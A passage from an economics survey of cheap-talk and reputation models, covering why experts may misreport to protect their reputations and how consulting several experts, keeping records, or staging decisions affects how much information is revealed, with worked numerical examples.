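Both of those models assume that the friend tells the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) lets her lie, and finds that she may do so to avoid being mistaken for someone with a bias. His example is a social scientist advising a policy maker. She isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist, and will discount her advice on other issues. So she may recommend affirmative action even if she cares only about good policy.

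Applied to peer review, the model has two periods, each with a new project that is equally likely to be good (state 1) or bad (state 0). The reviewer gets a private signal that is right with probability *p* = 0.75, then praises or criticises the project. The agency sets a budget *a* and loses (*a* − state)², so its best budget equals the probability that the project is good. The reviewer is unbiased with probability *r* = 0.5, in which case they have the same losses as the agency. A biased reviewer wants the largest possible budget whatever the project's quality. At the end of each period, everyone learns whether the project was good.

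In the second period, reputation no longer matters. The unbiased reviewer reports her signal and the biased one always praises. (Babbling is also an equilibrium, as always, but then reputation would be worthless from the start.) Criticism can come only from an unbiased reviewer, so it leads to a budget of 1 − *p*, or 0.25. Praise leads to a budget of

(1 − *r* + *rp*)/(2 − *r*),

which is 0.58 when *r* is 0.5. It would be 0.75 if the agency were sure that the reviewer was unbiased, and 0.5 if it were sure that she was biased. This is the only reason the unbiased reviewer cares about her reputation. She wants the agency to listen when she praises something.

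Now suppose that in the first period the unbiased reviewer is honest, while the biased one always praises after a good signal and does so with probability *z* after a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's reputation becomes

- *rp* / {*rp* + (1 − *r*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)*z*]} if she praised a project that proved good,
- *r*(1 − *p*) / {*r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)[1 − *p* + *pz*]} if she praised one that proved bad,
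- *r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *z*)] if she criticised the project, however it turned out.

A biased reviewer who cares equally about both periods always praises, so *z* = 1. The three reputations are then 0.43, 0.20 and 1. Praise lowers a reviewer's reputation even when it turns out to be right, because a biased reviewer is more likely than an unbiased one to have given it. Morris proves that this happens in every informative equilibrium.

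An unbiased reviewer who sees a good signal therefore faces a conflict. She thinks the ideal budget is 0.75. Praise gets 0.58 and criticism gets 0.25, so a dishonest criticism increases her expected loss in the first period by

(0.75 − 0.25)² − (0.75 − 0.58)² ≈ 0.222.

But it also convinces the agency that she is unbiased, which lowers her expected loss in the second period by about 0.0186. If the second decision is *k* times as important as the first, she tells the truth only if

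0.0186*k* ≤ 0.222,

so *k* can be at most about 12. Above that, the agency learns nothing in the first period in any equilibrium. Morris's general theorem is that the first-period advice becomes worthless whenever the second period is important enough.

All the information disappears even though the unbiased reviewer still wants to distinguish herself. In many models of signalling, a stronger wish to stand out makes it easier to do so, because the signal has a fixed disadvantage that only some people will accept. Here the harm from a false criticism depends on how much the agency believes it. If unbiased reviewers often criticise good projects, the agency gives criticism less weight, so each false criticism does less harm and unbiased reviewers have even less reason to be honest. Biased reviewers also have less to gain from praising projects, so they start to criticise too, until both types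 say the same things whatever they have seen.

#### Is a record worth keeping?

Morris identifies three effects of letting the agency learn about the reviewer from her first report. A biased reviewer may report more honestly to protect her reputation, and the agency may learn whether the reviewer is biased. Both effects help the agency, but the third, an unbiased reviewer's temptation to lie, hurts it.

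In this example, the biased reviewer doesn't behave any better. But when *k* is just under 12, what the agency learns about the reviewer is worth about 0.053, measured in units of the first decision. Just above 12, it learns nothing about her and also loses first-period advice worth 0.021. It would then do better to send the second project to an official who hadn't seen the first report. The lost advice tends to concern minor decisions, which limits the damage. A longer relationship doesn't necessarily help. Morris finds that even an extremely patient unbiased expert may have reason to lie when her reputation is poor.

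The result depends on everyone knowing which way a biased expert leans. If the alternative to an unbiased expert is an enemy in Sobel's sense, telling the truth doesn't make the unbiased expert look worse. If experts may be biased in either direction, honesty is again possible when there are only two signals, though with more signals their reports would probably cluster in the middle. An unbiased expert who dislikes lying is also more likely to stay honest. If an expert always knows the truth, or can later prove what she saw, the principal can treat any discrepancy as evidence of bias.

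An expert may also want to avoid seeming poorly informed. In an earlier draft, Morris (1997) considers a bad expert who is honest but poorly informed, whom he calls an "honest fool". Honest fools get promising signals about crazy schemes more often than competent experts do. A competent investment adviser who gets such a signal may therefore keep it to herself so that clients take her more conventional advice seriously.

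### When nobody asks any more

In Morris's model, the principal can always listen to the expert and then ignore her. But if following the expert's advice means hiring her to do the work, a bad reputation can end the relationship. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki gave the standard example in 2003. A mechanic sees whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up, and a dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. Future customers see which repairs the mechanic has made but not which the cars needed.

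An honest mechanic with a doubtful reputation will be tempted to do a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine, because another engine replacement might drive away future customers. Customers who understand this won't hire even an honest mechanic, who then can't rebuild that reputation. Pavesi and Scotti (2019) explain in *Good Lies* that the whole value of the relationship is lost.

This depends on the customers being short-lived. Each would rather someone else bore the cost of finding out whether the mechanic is honest. A single patient customer, such as a taxi company, would bring in enough cars to benefit from what it learned, and could eventually identify an honest mechanic.

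### Experts who want to look skilled

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied professional forecasters and advisers who don't care what the principal decides but want the principal to think they are well informed. In papers published in 2006, they found that full honesty usually isn't an equilibrium even for these experts.

Suppose half of all reviewers are skilled and always get the right signal, while the other half get the right signal only half the time. A reviewer doesn't know which kind she is, so from her point of view her signal is right 75 percent of the time, as in the funding example. If the agency expects honesty, it raises its probability that she is skilled from 1/2 to 2/3 after a correct report and lowers it to zero after a wrong one. She therefore reports whatever is most likely to prove right.

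When 40 percent of projects are good, this makes her honest, since a project with a "yes" signal is good two times in three. But suppose the agency is considering long shots, of which only 20 percent are good. After a "yes" signal, the chance that the project is good is

(0.2 × 0.75)/(0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.43.

"No" is the safer report for the reviewer, so she rejects every project and the agency learns nothing. If a good long shot gains three times as much as a bad one loses, the agency would have wanted to fund every project with a "yes" signal. Her reports cause it to miss all of them, even though she isn't biased against them.

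With finer signals, the same problem appears even when neither outcome is much more likely. Suppose a forecaster's private evidence points to 0.9, past experience suggests 0.5, and her best estimate from both is 0.7. If the principal judges her by how close her reported evidence comes to the truth, she will want to report something nearer 0.7 than 0.9. As on the sliding scale, the principal can't just correct for this, and only coarser messages are credible, even though she and the principal have no conflict of interest over the decision.

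In another paper, Pavesi and Scotti find that a good reputation for skill can give a biased expert more reason to misreport, because her advice carries more weight. A principal who suspects a serious conflict of interest may therefore be better off with a less highly regarded adviser.

### Choosing when to speak

Forecasters often choose when to make a prediction as well as what to predict. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) consider an analyst who knows whether she is competent. A competent analyst may learn the outcome of a future event as time passes, while a quack never learns anything. Both types care about their reputation before and after the event.

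Their simplest version has two equally likely outcomes and two dates for making a prediction. To put numbers on it, suppose half of analysts are competent, and a competent one has a 50 percent chance of learning the outcome at each date if she doesn't know it yet. Suppose also that an analyst's income is proportional to the square of the odds that she is competent, so that the stars earn far more than the rest. In equilibrium, a competent analyst speaks as soon as she knows the outcome. A quack is indifferent between guessing early, guessing late and saying nothing. Her reputation changes as follows:

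| What the analyst does | Reputation before the outcome is known | Reputation if she proves right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts at the first date | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Predicts at the second date | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Says nothing | 0.51 after the first date | – |

An analyst who makes a prediction takes a risk, because a wrong one leaves them with a reputation of zero, whereas never making one leaves them with 0.56.

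Correct early predictions must bring a larger reward than correct late ones, because otherwise competent analysts would wait. But quacks must not find guessing early more attractive than guessing late, so those who wait are compensated with a better reputation while they stay silent. Early predictions are therefore more informative than late ones, although the public is sceptical of both.

Studies of company earnings forecasts have also found that earlier ones are more informative. The usual explanation is that later analysts copy earlier ones, but Smirnov and Starkov's model produces the same pattern with a single analyst, who has nobody to copy. Their explanation depends on large rewards for the best reputations. If income rises too slowly with reputation, quacks won't gamble, and predictions can only come at one agreed date.

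A principal who can commit to a test can decide in advance which predictions will count. With election forecasters in mind, Rahul Deb, Mallesh Pai and Maher Said (2018) studied a principal who wants to hire only a skilled forecaster. The forecaster receives new information over time and may distort her reports to seem better informed. They found that the best test without random elements uses only one prediction, made at a carefully chosen time. Judging her on the whole series would give her more opportunities to manipulate her record.

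### Can a record replace the expert's commitment?

Lipnowski and Ravid's think tank would gain from committing to a disclosure policy, and so would an expert who always wants projects funded. Suppose she knows whether each project is good, and 40 percent of them are. Her clients each consider one project, and gain 1 from funding a good one and lose 1 from funding a bad one. The best policy for her is to recommend every good project and two thirds of the bad ones. A recommended project is then exactly as likely to be good as bad, so clients are just willing to fund it, and she gets 80 percent of projects funded instead of the 40 percent she would get by being honest. (The clients gain nothing on average, so they would prefer honesty.)

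A public record that lets each client compare her past recommendations with what happened can't enforce this policy, because clients can't tell whether any particular lie was one of the two thirds she is allowed or an extra one. She must therefore be willing to reject a bad project each time she sees one. She would then do equally well over her career by rejecting all of them, which would get only the good projects funded. Her average payoff therefore can't exceed 0.40, however patient she is. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and Eric Maskin proved the general result behind this argument in 1990.

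*Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) compares several ways around the problem. James Best and Daniel Quigley add the missing information to the record. In a simple version of their idea, the expert privately rolls a die whenever she sees a bad project, and may recommend it only if the die shows 1 to 4. The current client doesn't see the roll, but all later clients do, so they can check whether she followed the rule. The expert would rather hide a roll that exposes an extra lie, so Best and Quigley assume that a third party can commit to keeping an honest record.

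Laurent Mathevet, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti instead assume some chance that the expert automatically follows the best policy. A patient expert can then get almost the full 0.80 by building a reputation for being this type.

Pei doesn't allow anyone to commit. Clients see the whole history of states and recommendations, but they don't know how much the expert dislikes lying. Her cost of lying, *c*, is measured as a share of what she gains from getting a project funded. Every possible cost is below 1, so if clients believed her, any type of expert would lie about a bad project. In the 2020 draft, Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, the highest average payoff that a very patient expert can approach is

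*q*{1 + (*c*₁ − *c*)/[2*q* + *c*₁(1 − 2*q*)]},

where *q* is the share of good projects and *c*₁ is the highest cost that clients consider possible. If the expert has no qualms about lying, her payoff is 0.62 when *c*₁ is 0.5 and 0.77 when it is 0.9. It approaches 0.80 as *c*₁ approaches 1.

A very patient expert benefits by imitating the type who most dislikes lying, whom clients trust most. The initial probability of that type doesn't affect the limit, because a very patient expert loses little by spending a long time building her reputation. The type who most dislikes lying has nobody more trustworthy to imitate, so she still gets only 0.40.

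| Arrangement | What later clients see | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record | Past recommendations and true states | None |
| Best and Quigley | The result of the expert's private lottery as well | Someone keeps the record honestly |
| Mathevet and colleagues | Past recommendations and how they turned out | The expert may be automatically following the best policy |
| Pei | All past states, recommendations and other messages | The expert's dislike of lying is unknown and may be nearly strong enough to stop her |

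Unscrupulous experts don't always benefit from more scruples among other experts. If experts can only make recommendations, and some might dislike lying so much that they never do it, other fairly ethical experts can get the full benefits of honesty by imitating them. These imitators are then less willing to tell the occasional lies that give the unscrupulous cover. If sending other messages is also possible and free, this problem disappears, because an ethical expert can credibly identify herself at the start.

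Pei calls the main result a "proof of concept" because more general games are extremely difficult to analyze. I find the die easier to imagine in practice than a population with exactly the right range of consciences, although the die requires a trustworthy record keeper.

### Starting with small stakes

The expert may also be unsure about the principal. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the expert's preferences are known but the principal may have a hidden bias. For example, a manufacturer advising a retailer on prices may not know whether the retailer will use the information as the manufacturer would like. Either party can choose how much is at stake in each period.

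Suppose the state is 0 or 1. A biased principal adds 1 to whatever the expert reports, while an unbiased principal follows the report. If the true state is 1, the expert wants the principal to choose 1. An honest report would lead a biased principal to choose 2, while a false report of 0 would lead to the choice of 1. But the same false report would lead an unbiased principal to choose 0. The expert therefore tells the truth only if the chance that the principal will add 1 is no more than one half.

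If the principal is biased with probability 0.7, a single conversation is useless. With two periods, the best arrangement puts 20 percent of the total stakes in the first and 80 percent in the second. A biased principal can get what it wants in the first period, but the expert will then tell it nothing in the second. By holding back, it gives up 0.2 × 1, which equals the 0.8 × ¼ it would lose without the expert's later information, so it is willing to randomise. In equilibrium, the overall chance of a biased action in the first period is 0.4. If the principal holds back, the probability that it is biased falls from 0.7 to 0.5, which is just low enough for the expert to tell the truth again.

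With a larger bias *b*, even more of the stakes have to wait, because the share left for the second period is

4*b*²/(1 + 4*b*²).

Atakan and colleagues find that with more periods, the stakes start smaller and grow over time, and that both parties want to spread the stakes over as many periods as possible. Neither wants to expose a biased principal straight away. The expert benefits, on average, from informing even a biased principal, but could no longer do so once the bias was certain.

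Small early stakes don't suit every relationship. In Sobel's model, they make the enemy honest only until the big decision arrives. In Morris's model, they can keep an unbiased reviewer from giving praise, because she has too much to lose later if she does.

### Lies that help a principal choose

An expert's lies can also help a principal decide whether to keep her. If biased and unbiased experts both tell the truth, the principal learns who is skilled but nothing about who is biased. Pavesi and Scotti show that the principal may therefore choose better experts if some of the biased ones lie.

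In their model, the principal makes two decisions, and after the first it can keep the expert or replace her with a new one. Suppose the state is equally likely to favour acting or doing nothing. Half of experts are skilled and always right, while the rest in effect toss a coin. Independently, half are biased towards acting. For the second decision, biased experts will always recommend acting, so only an expert who is both skilled and unbiased is useful. A new expert has a 25 percent chance of being both.

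If everyone is honest at first, the principal keeps an expert who is right and replaces one who is wrong. The expert in the second period is then skilled and unbiased with probability

0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125.

The first term is the chance that the principal started with such an expert, who is always right and so keeps the job. The second is the chance that the principal replaces the original expert with one of this type.

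If biased experts lie half the time when their signal favors not acting, they make more mistakes, so the principal replaces experts 31.25 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. The probability of having a skilled, unbiased expert in the second period rises to 0.328. But the first decision suffers, and the principal gains overall only if the second decision is more than eight times as important as the first.

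Lies by unbiased experts who want to prove their integrity are much less useful, because they also make it harder to identify skilled experts. Pavesi and Scotti find that these lies never improve the principal's later choice of expert if the biased experts are honest. If both kinds of expert lie, the choice can improve only if the biased ones lie more.

The experts' concern for their careers determines whether the principal gets honesty or useful lies, so the principal can't simply choose between them. In this example, biased experts lie half the time if they put about 57 percent of the weight on the second period, and all experts can be honest if they put at least 60 percent on it. Making experts care slightly more about their future could therefore hurt a principal whose most important decision is still to come.

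## Asking more than one expert

A principal who doubts one expert can ask another. When the state lies on a sliding scale, one expert can credibly report only a vague range, but two can sometimes reveal the exact state. The principal can compare their reports on the same question, or ask each about a different part of it.

### Comparing reports

Suppose an enthusiast with a bias of 0.1 and a sceptic with a bias of −0.1 both know the state and report on it at the same time. If the reports match, the principal believes them. If the enthusiast reports *e* and the sceptic reports a different state, *s*, the principal knows that somebody lied but not who.

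Suppose the enthusiast reports *e* and the sceptic reports *s*. If the true state is *s*, the enthusiast would gain from any action between *s* and *s* + 0.2. If it is *e*, the sceptic would gain from any action between *e* − 0.2 and *e*. To deter lying, the principal has to choose an action outside both ranges. For example, if the enthusiast says 0.5 and the sceptic says 0.4, the principal must avoid everything between 0.3 and 0.6, and could choose 0.2. An enthusiast who had seen 0.4 would then end up 0.3 from her ideal, rather than 0.1 if she had been honest.

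Each range covers at most a fifth of the scale, so a suitable action always exists. Both experts therefore tell the truth, and the principal loses nothing. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that opposed experts can make a decision fully efficient in this way. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found the exact limit. On this scale, the sizes of the two biases can add up to at most ½. So two opposed experts with biases of 0.25 each can reveal everything, although either alone would be useless.

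Two enthusiasts are even easier to handle. The principal takes the lower of their reports, so neither can raise the action alone, however biased they are. They can raise it together, though, and Battaglini points out that if they agree beforehand to exaggerate, neither has a reason to back out. With biases of 0.1, both would add 0.1 to the truth, and an unsuspecting principal would lose as much as under full delegation.

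The experts also have to report simultaneously, because an enthusiast who hears a colleague exaggerate by 0.1 will repeat the figure. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), also by Krishna and Morgan, shows that experts who speak in turn never reveal everything, and that a second expert with the same direction of bias adds nothing. A second expert with the opposite bias always helps, and full revelation becomes possible if the experts can also rebut each other.

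Sobel's survey raises a different doubt: experts may not play an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. Suppose 60 percent of projects are good, so an agency without advice would fund everything. Two reviewers see the same signal, which is right 75 percent of the time, and care only about getting projects funded. If the agency rejects any project they disagree about, honesty is an equilibrium, and 55 percent of projects get funded. But babbling, where the agency learns nothing from the reviewers, is also an equilibrium, and every project gets funded, so it is hard to see why the reviewers would choose honesty.

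### When experts make mistakes

After mismatched reports of 0.5 and 0.4, the principal has to believe that the state is 0.2, or at least act as if it is. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this because Bayes' rule doesn't apply to reports that never occur in equilibrium. Battaglini calls such equilibria "just a theoretical possibility" and shows that they don't survive small errors.

Suppose each expert has a tiny chance of seeing a random number instead of the state. Honest experts will occasionally disagree, and when they do, each is equally likely to be wrong. The principal's best response is roughly the midpoint of their reports. So however rare the errors are, an enthusiast who sees 0.4 can say 0.6 while the other expert honestly reports 0.4, and get the 0.5 she wants.

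Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, repair the method by having each expert report only part of the answer. For example, with biases of 0.05 in either direction, the scale can be divided into seven blocks of seven cells each. The first expert reports the correct cell's position within its block. The second reports the block number plus the position minus one, starting again from 1 after 7. The principal can work out the cell from the two numbers together but learns little from either one alone.

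A state of 0.4 is in the sixth cell of the third block, so the first expert should say 6 and the second should say 1. The principal then chooses 0.398. If the first expert says 5 instead, the principal concludes that the state is in the fifth cell of the fourth block, and chooses 0.520. An expert who wants 0.45 prefers the honest outcome. (If the second expert simply named the block, the first could move the action by a single cell, and would.)

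Every pair of numbers corresponds to some cell, so the principal never has to interpret an impossible pair. Since the experts strictly prefer honesty, a small enough chance of error doesn't change their behaviour. Excluding losses from errors, the principal's expected loss is about 0.00003, compared with 0.016 with one expert with this bias.

The scale has to be long enough for lies to overshoot. With *n* blocks of *n* cells, this pattern requires

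2*b* ≤ (*n* − 2)/*n*²,

which is possible only for biases up to 1/16. At the usual *b* = 0.1 it fails.

It also fails if each expert always sees the state slightly wrongly. An expert whose signal is near the edge of a cell can't be sure that the other expert's signal is in the same cell, so she second-guesses her report. The other expert anticipates this, and the confusion can spread to signals farther from the edges. Ambrus and Lu say they don't know in general how much one round of talk can then convey. With certain kinds of error, two rounds are enough if the scale is long. The first expert begins by announcing cell boundaries that put everything the other expert could have seen in one cell.

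They present all this as a method for a principal who can tell the experts how to report but can't commit to a decision, not as a description of how people talk.

### Dividing the question

In Battaglini's 2002 model, two experts can generally reveal everything about a decision with two dimensions, however large their biases.

Suppose an agency must set budgets for two projects with merits θ₁ and θ₂. Reviewer A wants project 1's budget to exceed its merit by 0.3 and project 2's by 0.1. Reviewer B wants 0.1 extra for project 1 and 0.3 for project 2. Neither would be honest about the merit of either project. But the agency can ask A for θ₁ + 3θ₂ and B for 3θ₁ + θ₂, then solve the two equations for θ₁ and θ₂.

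If the merits are 0.4 and 0.6, the honest answers are 2.2 and 1.8. If A says 2.6, the budgets change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.35 and 0.75. A wanted 0.7 and 0.7, so her loss rises from

0.3² + 0.1² = 0.100 to 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.125.

An answer of 1.8 would give both projects 0.45, and her loss would also be 0.125. If B reports honestly, A can move the budgets only along one line, where she has to take three units from one project for every unit she gives the other. That line is at right angles to her bias, so the honest point is the best one on it for her, and it would be even if her bias were ten times as large.

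Levy and Razin found that a single expert's comparisons affect the estimated total. The second reviewer's report also removes this problem.

No pair of answers is contradictory if budgets can take any value, so the equilibrium still holds if errors are rare. Battaglini also shows that, with squared losses, the reviewers couldn't agree on any other pair of reports that both would stick to. The reviewers don't need to know each other's biases in full, but the agency must know the direction of both. The method fails only if the two biases lie along the same line. If they almost do, the two questions are nearly the same, and a small error in either answer changes the budgets a lot.

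Battaglini opens with the US House's 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, in which supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and opponents presented evidence about jobs. I don't think this example fits the theory very well, because in the equilibrium each side would report on the issue where it agreed with the House, not the one it was fighting over.

### When budgets have limits

Real budgets can't be negative or unlimited. If A answered 5 in the example above, the agency would calculate a budget of 1.65 for project 2. If the most it can award is 1, it knows that someone has lied, and it again needs an action that punishes both reviewers. Since both want more money for both projects, it can punish them by funding neither.

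In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) show that such an action may not exist. Let both budgets run from 0 to 1. An enthusiast wants 0.6 more for each project, while a partisan wants 0.1 less for project 1 and 0.1 more for project 2. Suppose the enthusiast reports merits of 0.1 and 0, and the partisan reports 0 and 0.

If the partisan is telling the truth, the enthusiast would prefer any other pair of budgets to two zeros, so the agency can deter her from lying only by choosing two zeros. But if the enthusiast is telling the truth, the partisan wants budgets of 0 and 0.1. Two zeros are closer to his ideal than the correct budgets are, so he would gain from lying if the agency chose two zeros. No response deters both experts, so full revelation is impossible. Battaglini's method would have worked if there were no limits on the budgets.

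Whether large biases prevent full revelation depends on the shape of the set of possible actions. In one of Ambrus and Takahashi's examples, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst favours education and the other the military. Ambrus and Takahashi's general condition implies that full revelation is possible however biased the analysts are, because the policymaker can respond to contradictory reports by spending the whole budget on healthcare. If the set of possible actions has a smooth edge instead of corners, no single action is worst for both experts unless their biases point in exactly the same direction.

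Small biases are less of a problem only if the principal may react sharply to small disagreements between the experts. If nearly identical reports must lead to nearly identical actions, even tiny biases rule out full revelation on a smooth-edged two-dimensional set, again unless the biases point the same way.

### Experts who run the same test

In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021), two experts with the same preferences each publicly choose a test, see its result privately and report it to the principal. If they choose the same test, they see the same result, so the principal can catch either of them lying.

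Lipnowski and Ravid's lawmaker could consult two think tanks in this way. Both use a test that names reform 2 whenever it is good and one time in three when it is bad. If they report the same result, the lawmaker passes the reform it names. If they disagree, he thinks each reform is equally likely to be the good one and keeps the status quo, which both think tanks like least. Both therefore report honestly, and each gets an average payoff of 5/3, the same as if it could commit to a disclosure policy. The lawmaker's payoff is still 1/9.

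Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou prove that a punishment of this kind always exists when the experts use the test that suits them best, but it may not exist for other tests. In their example, a partly informative test, which leaves the probability of one state at either 0.3 or 0.6, works. A fully informative test would not work, because a decision-maker who was certain of the truth would take the actions the experts like least.

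The lawmaker does better in another equilibrium, in which both think tanks use a test that always identifies the good reform. He gets ⅓, but each think tank gets only 1.5, so Sobel's objection applies here too.

### Whom to ask

Experts who form independent judgements are harder to check against each other. In the funding example, suppose two reviewers get separate signals about each project, and each signal is right 75 percent of the time. Even if both reviewers are honest, they will disagree on 37.5 percent of projects, so disagreement is poor evidence of lying.

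Adding a second reviewer can make the first less honest. If both tell the truth, the principal should fund only the projects that both recommend, which is worth 0.1875 per project instead of 0.15. A reviewer with a "no" signal then knows her report matters only when the other says "yes". In that case the two signals cancel out, and the project is good with probability 0.4 instead of the 2/11 her signal alone would imply. Getting it funded is worth 1 − 1.2λ to her, so she is honest only if λ is at least 0.83. If the principal asked her alone, 0.61 would be enough.

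*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) finds the same effect in a model where a leader can consult a loyalist, a better-informed but more biased specialist, or both. The state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The leader and the specialist each get a separate yes-or-no signal, which is "yes" with a probability equal to the state. The loyalist gets a similar signal, but it is sometimes reversed.

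Exaggerating is safer for the specialist when the leader knows more from other sources, because a lie then changes the action less. If the leader consults only the specialist, changing a "no" to a "yes" raises the action by 1/4. This overshoots what the specialist wants by enough to deter the lie unless his bias is more than 1/8. If the leader also has a third signal of the same quality, the lie raises the action by only 1/5, and the specialist will tell it if his bias is more than 1/10.

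Suppose the loyalist has a bias of 0.05 and a signal that is reversed 10 percent of the time, and that consulting advisers costs almost nothing. Working through the model's equations gives:

| Specialist's bias | Whom the leader should consult | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.110 | Both | 0.037 |
| 0.110 to 0.125 | The specialist only | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | The loyalist only | 0.047 |

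So as the specialist becomes more biased, the leader should first dismiss the loyalist, whose presence would make the specialist dishonest. The leader should dismiss the specialist and bring the loyalist back only when the specialist would lie even without the loyalist there. If the loyalist's answers are partly random, the leader can keep consulting both at somewhat higher levels of bias, but the order of dismissals stays the same.

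Migrow and colleagues compare the middle case to Barack Obama's decision to keep Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defense secretary, and the last to Jimmy Carter's reliance on inexperienced associates from Georgia. Both presidents probably had other reasons for these choices. In an extension, the leader isn't sure how biased the specialist is. As the specialist comes to seem more trustworthy, the leader may start consulting the loyalist as well.

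### More than two

Sobel also notes that the theory can't explain why people consult more than two experts. If two can reveal everything, a third is redundant, yet committees are often much larger.

Part of the answer may be that comparing two reports requires an action that both experts dislike. With three experts who all know the state, the principal can follow any two who agree, so no single liar can change the outcome. More experts also help when experts make mistakes. In *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, Rubanov (2025) constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of experts grows. This holds even if each expert can send only two messages, has a bias almost as large as the scale, and occasionally sees a random number instead of the state.

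Consulting more experts doesn't always help a principal who is unsure of their motives. Karakoç (2022) finds in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* that one expert may be better than two if each might be either moderately or extremely biased. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, considers a principal who pays to consult experts one after another and can't commit to when it will stop. Some experts are unbiased, while others want the highest possible action and imitate the unbiased ones so that the principal won't ask anyone else. Each expert tends to reveal less when the principal consults more widely, so the principal can be worse off when more experts are available or consulting them becomes cheaper.

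## Getting experts to find out, prove and explain

So far the expert in the funding example has received her signal without effort. If she has to read the proposals to get it, several of the devices that keep her honest give her no reason to read them. Fonseca's threat, at its mildest, leaves an expert with λ = 0 indifferent between telling the truth and lying after a "no" signal, so she would do just as well by recommending every project without reading any proposals. Guo and Hörner's entitlement has the same weakness, and so does a quota if the expert cares only about funding.

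If the principal makes its threat harsher and always stops listening after the first failure, the expert will read each proposal as long as the burden of reading it is less than about 0.08 of the value of a funded project. But this lowers the principal's payoff from 0.089 to 0.064.

The expert's effort matters because the value of her honest advice depends heavily on her accuracy. Her advice is worth 0.15 per project if she is 75 percent accurate, 0.25 if careful reading raises her accuracy to 85 percent, and nothing if careless reading lowers it to 60 percent.

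### Who looks hardest

Suppose a minister must choose between two policies, L and R. One of them works, and everyone gets 1 if the minister picks it and 0 otherwise. The minister is 70 percent sure that R works. An adviser can find out for certain, but must pay to do so. The table shows the most that advisers with different opinions would pay.

| Adviser's confidence in R | If the minister follows any recommendation | If the minister gives up R only when shown proof |
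|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The middle column follows a simple example from *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022). An adviser who is already 90 percent sure of the answer expects to gain little by checking, so the most uncertain adviser works hardest. In the last column, an adviser who thinks the minister is wrong has to find proof to change the decision, so the adviser who disagrees most works hardest.

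In the main model of Dur and Swank's *Producing and Manipulating Information* (2003), the policy maker can't check what the adviser has found. Advisers with no strong leaning put in the most effort, but in doubtful cases their recommendations differ from what a partisan policy maker would want. The best compromise is an adviser who leans the same way as the policy maker, but less strongly. When effort instead determines whether the adviser finds evidence that anyone can check, the policy maker should appoint someone with the opposite view.

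Checkable evidence isn't enough by itself to reverse the result. Dur and Swank also consider an adviser who always has evidence to show, but whose effort determines how reliable that evidence is. The policy maker can't see that effort, and the adviser can stay silent. In this case, the less partisan adviser is again the best choice.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) examines the case for a dissenting adviser. The principal and the adviser want the same action in every state, but they disagree about which states are likely. The adviser is more likely to find a piece of evidence if he puts in more effort, and he can hide what he finds but not fake it.

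Suppose the principal expects the state to be 0 and the adviser expects it to be 1. Each is uncertain, with a variance of 1, and the evidence is equally noisy, so each would move halfway from their old estimate to the value in the evidence. Without evidence, the adviser thinks the principal's action will be 1 too low. With evidence, he expects them to differ by 0.5, so the squared loss he attributes to their disagreement falls from 1 to 0.25. Evidence also reduces the expected loss from uncertainty by 0.5, whether or not the two agree. If the principal always sees what the adviser finds, evidence is therefore worth 1.25 to this adviser, compared with 0.5 to one who agrees with the principal.

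When only the adviser sees the evidence, he has another reason to search. He will hide evidence that would move the principal away from his view, so the principal becomes suspicious when he shows nothing. If the principal expects him to find evidence half the time, the principal responds to silence with an action of about −0.15 instead of 0. This makes evidence worth at least 0.3 more to him. Che and Kartik call this the motive of avoiding prejudice.

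However, the expert hides any evidence that would lead the principal to choose an action between about −1.15 and −0.15. He doesn't hide evidence of a still lower state, because it would convince even him that −0.15 was too high. The principal expects more than a third of the possible evidence to fall in the hidden range. When the difference of opinion is small, though, the loss from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the gain in effort. Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is always better for the principal than none.

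A difference in what the two want doesn't work as well. An adviser who only prefers higher actions doesn't expect the evidence to raise the principal's action. If the principal sees everything he finds, he works no harder than an unbiased adviser. If he can hide evidence, he works somewhat harder to avoid suspicion, but in Che and Kartik's numerical example the extra effort outweighs the lost information only when his bias is large. The two kinds of difference can reinforce or offset each other. If the adviser above also wanted the action to be 1 higher, publicly visible evidence would be worth 2.25 to him. If he wanted it 1 higher but expected the state to be −1, the evidence would be worth only 0.25, because he would expect it to lower the principal's action.

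Under delegation, the adviser has no one to persuade, so he gains less from finding evidence. If the adviser in the example could choose the action himself, finding evidence would be worth 0.5 to him instead of 1.25. This qualifies Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 finding that giving people authority makes them more willing to gather information. In their model, both parties would choose the same action if they learned nothing, so an ignorant adviser gains nothing from having authority. Che and Kartik's adviser does gain, because he can act on his prior opinion, which gives him less reason to look for evidence.

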